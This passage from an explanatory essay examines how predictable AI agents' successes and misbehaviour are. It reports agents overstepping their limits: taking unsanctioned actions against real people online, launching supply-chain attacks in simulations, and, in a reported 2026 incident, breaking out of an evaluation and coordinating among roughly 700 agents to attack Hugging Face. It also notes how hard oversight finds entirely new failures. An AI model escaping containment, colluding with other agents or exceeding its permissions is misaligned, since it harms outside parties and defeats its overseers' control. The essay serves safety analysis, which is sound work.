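Each agent also rated its confidence after finishing a task. Average confidence was closer to the success rate in recent models than in older ones. On the general tasks, however, confidence ratings didn't become noticeably better at separating successes from failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell from those ratings which tasks to check.

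### Whether more capable agents are steadier

More recent results seem to show agents becoming much more consistent. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% on this task. The rate could be lower on a real network, because a set-up error gave the models more access than AISI intended and no human defenders responded to the attack.

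But GPT-5.6 Sol was just as consistent, since it failed every time. Results vary most when an agent succeeds about half the time. As models improve, they go from almost always failing at a task to sometimes succeeding and then to almost always succeeding, so the result becomes harder to predict before it becomes easier. Claude Mythos Preview was at the middle stage, taking over the earlier network in 3 of 10 runs and then in 6 of 10.

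Better agents can therefore become steadier on any particular task without becoming easier to forecast in general, because people tend to give an agent longer tasks once it masters the current ones, and it may again succeed only sometimes. The Zero Energy results support the view that agents become steadier as they become more capable, even over many hours of work. Rabanser and colleagues found evidence against this view on more ordinary tasks, although they used only two sets of tasks and didn't test either version of Astra.

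An agent can also reach the same result in very different ways. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Someone who correctly predicted that the model would succeed could still have been badly wrong about the cost.

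Greater capability can make an agent's harmful acts harder to predict by raising their rate above zero. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation, so this part of its behaviour was easy to forecast. A model that attacks in 29.2% of runs is much more dangerous and also harder to forecast.

### New settings

GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tasks, but it attacked more than four times as often in AISI's simulation. A developer can't say which model misbehaves more without knowing how often each kind of situation will arise. If both kinds of misbehaviour count equally and every real task resembles either the coding tasks or the simulation, GPT-6 Astra would misbehave more often overall if more than about one task in 320 resembled the simulation. OpenAI's usual safeguards would raise that threshold by blocking some of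 the attacks.

Forecasts work better when the new situation resembles old ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' scores on standard tests from older models' scores and a few of the new model's own. For eight models from early 2025, the typical error was between 6 and 12 points with one known score and between 0.5 and 4 points with ten. Models that do well on one standard test usually do well on similar ones, so the older results already contain most of the information needed for the prediction.

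AISI had less evidence for its prediction about Zero Energy. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would take it over. Its evaluators had tested many models on earlier networks, but each of those networks had a planted way in. AISI also found that knowing about past incidents helped it design tests for misbehaviour, but Help Net Security quotes it as calling the detection of entirely new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

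### Shared causes and interacting agents

Calculations of how often rare acts will occur assume that runs are independent, but many runs can fail for the same reason. AISI ran one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, but they had no explicit rules for using it. OpenAI notes that AISI considers the lack of explicit rules a possible cause.

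If the unclear instructions were the cause, we can infer little from the 10 in 122 rate about how agents behave when the instructions are clear. Evaluators would learn more by varying the instructions than by running the same challenge another thousand times.

Clean tests are also weaker evidence of safety when the runs share causes. Suppose a developer's 3,000 clean runs consist of 30 runs on each of 100 disks, and the agent always does the same thing on the same disk. The developer has effectively run only 100 tests, so the upper limit on the deletion rate is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

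They can also make the total much harder to predict. If each of a million owners has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of losing their photographs, about ten will lose them. Suppose instead that the only danger is a software update with a 1 in 100,000 chance of making every copy of the agent delete the photographs. Each owner's risk is the same, and the expected number of losses is still ten. But the actual number will almost certainly be zero, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that it is a million.

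Agents can also influence one another. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach by agents that had broken out of an OpenAI evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

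A small individual risk can become a large one in such a group. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack by itself, and that 700 agents take part whenever any agent starts one. The chance that at least one agent starts an attack is 70%, so each agent has about a 41% chance of taking part. A developer who had tested the agents separately would have expected only one or two to attack.
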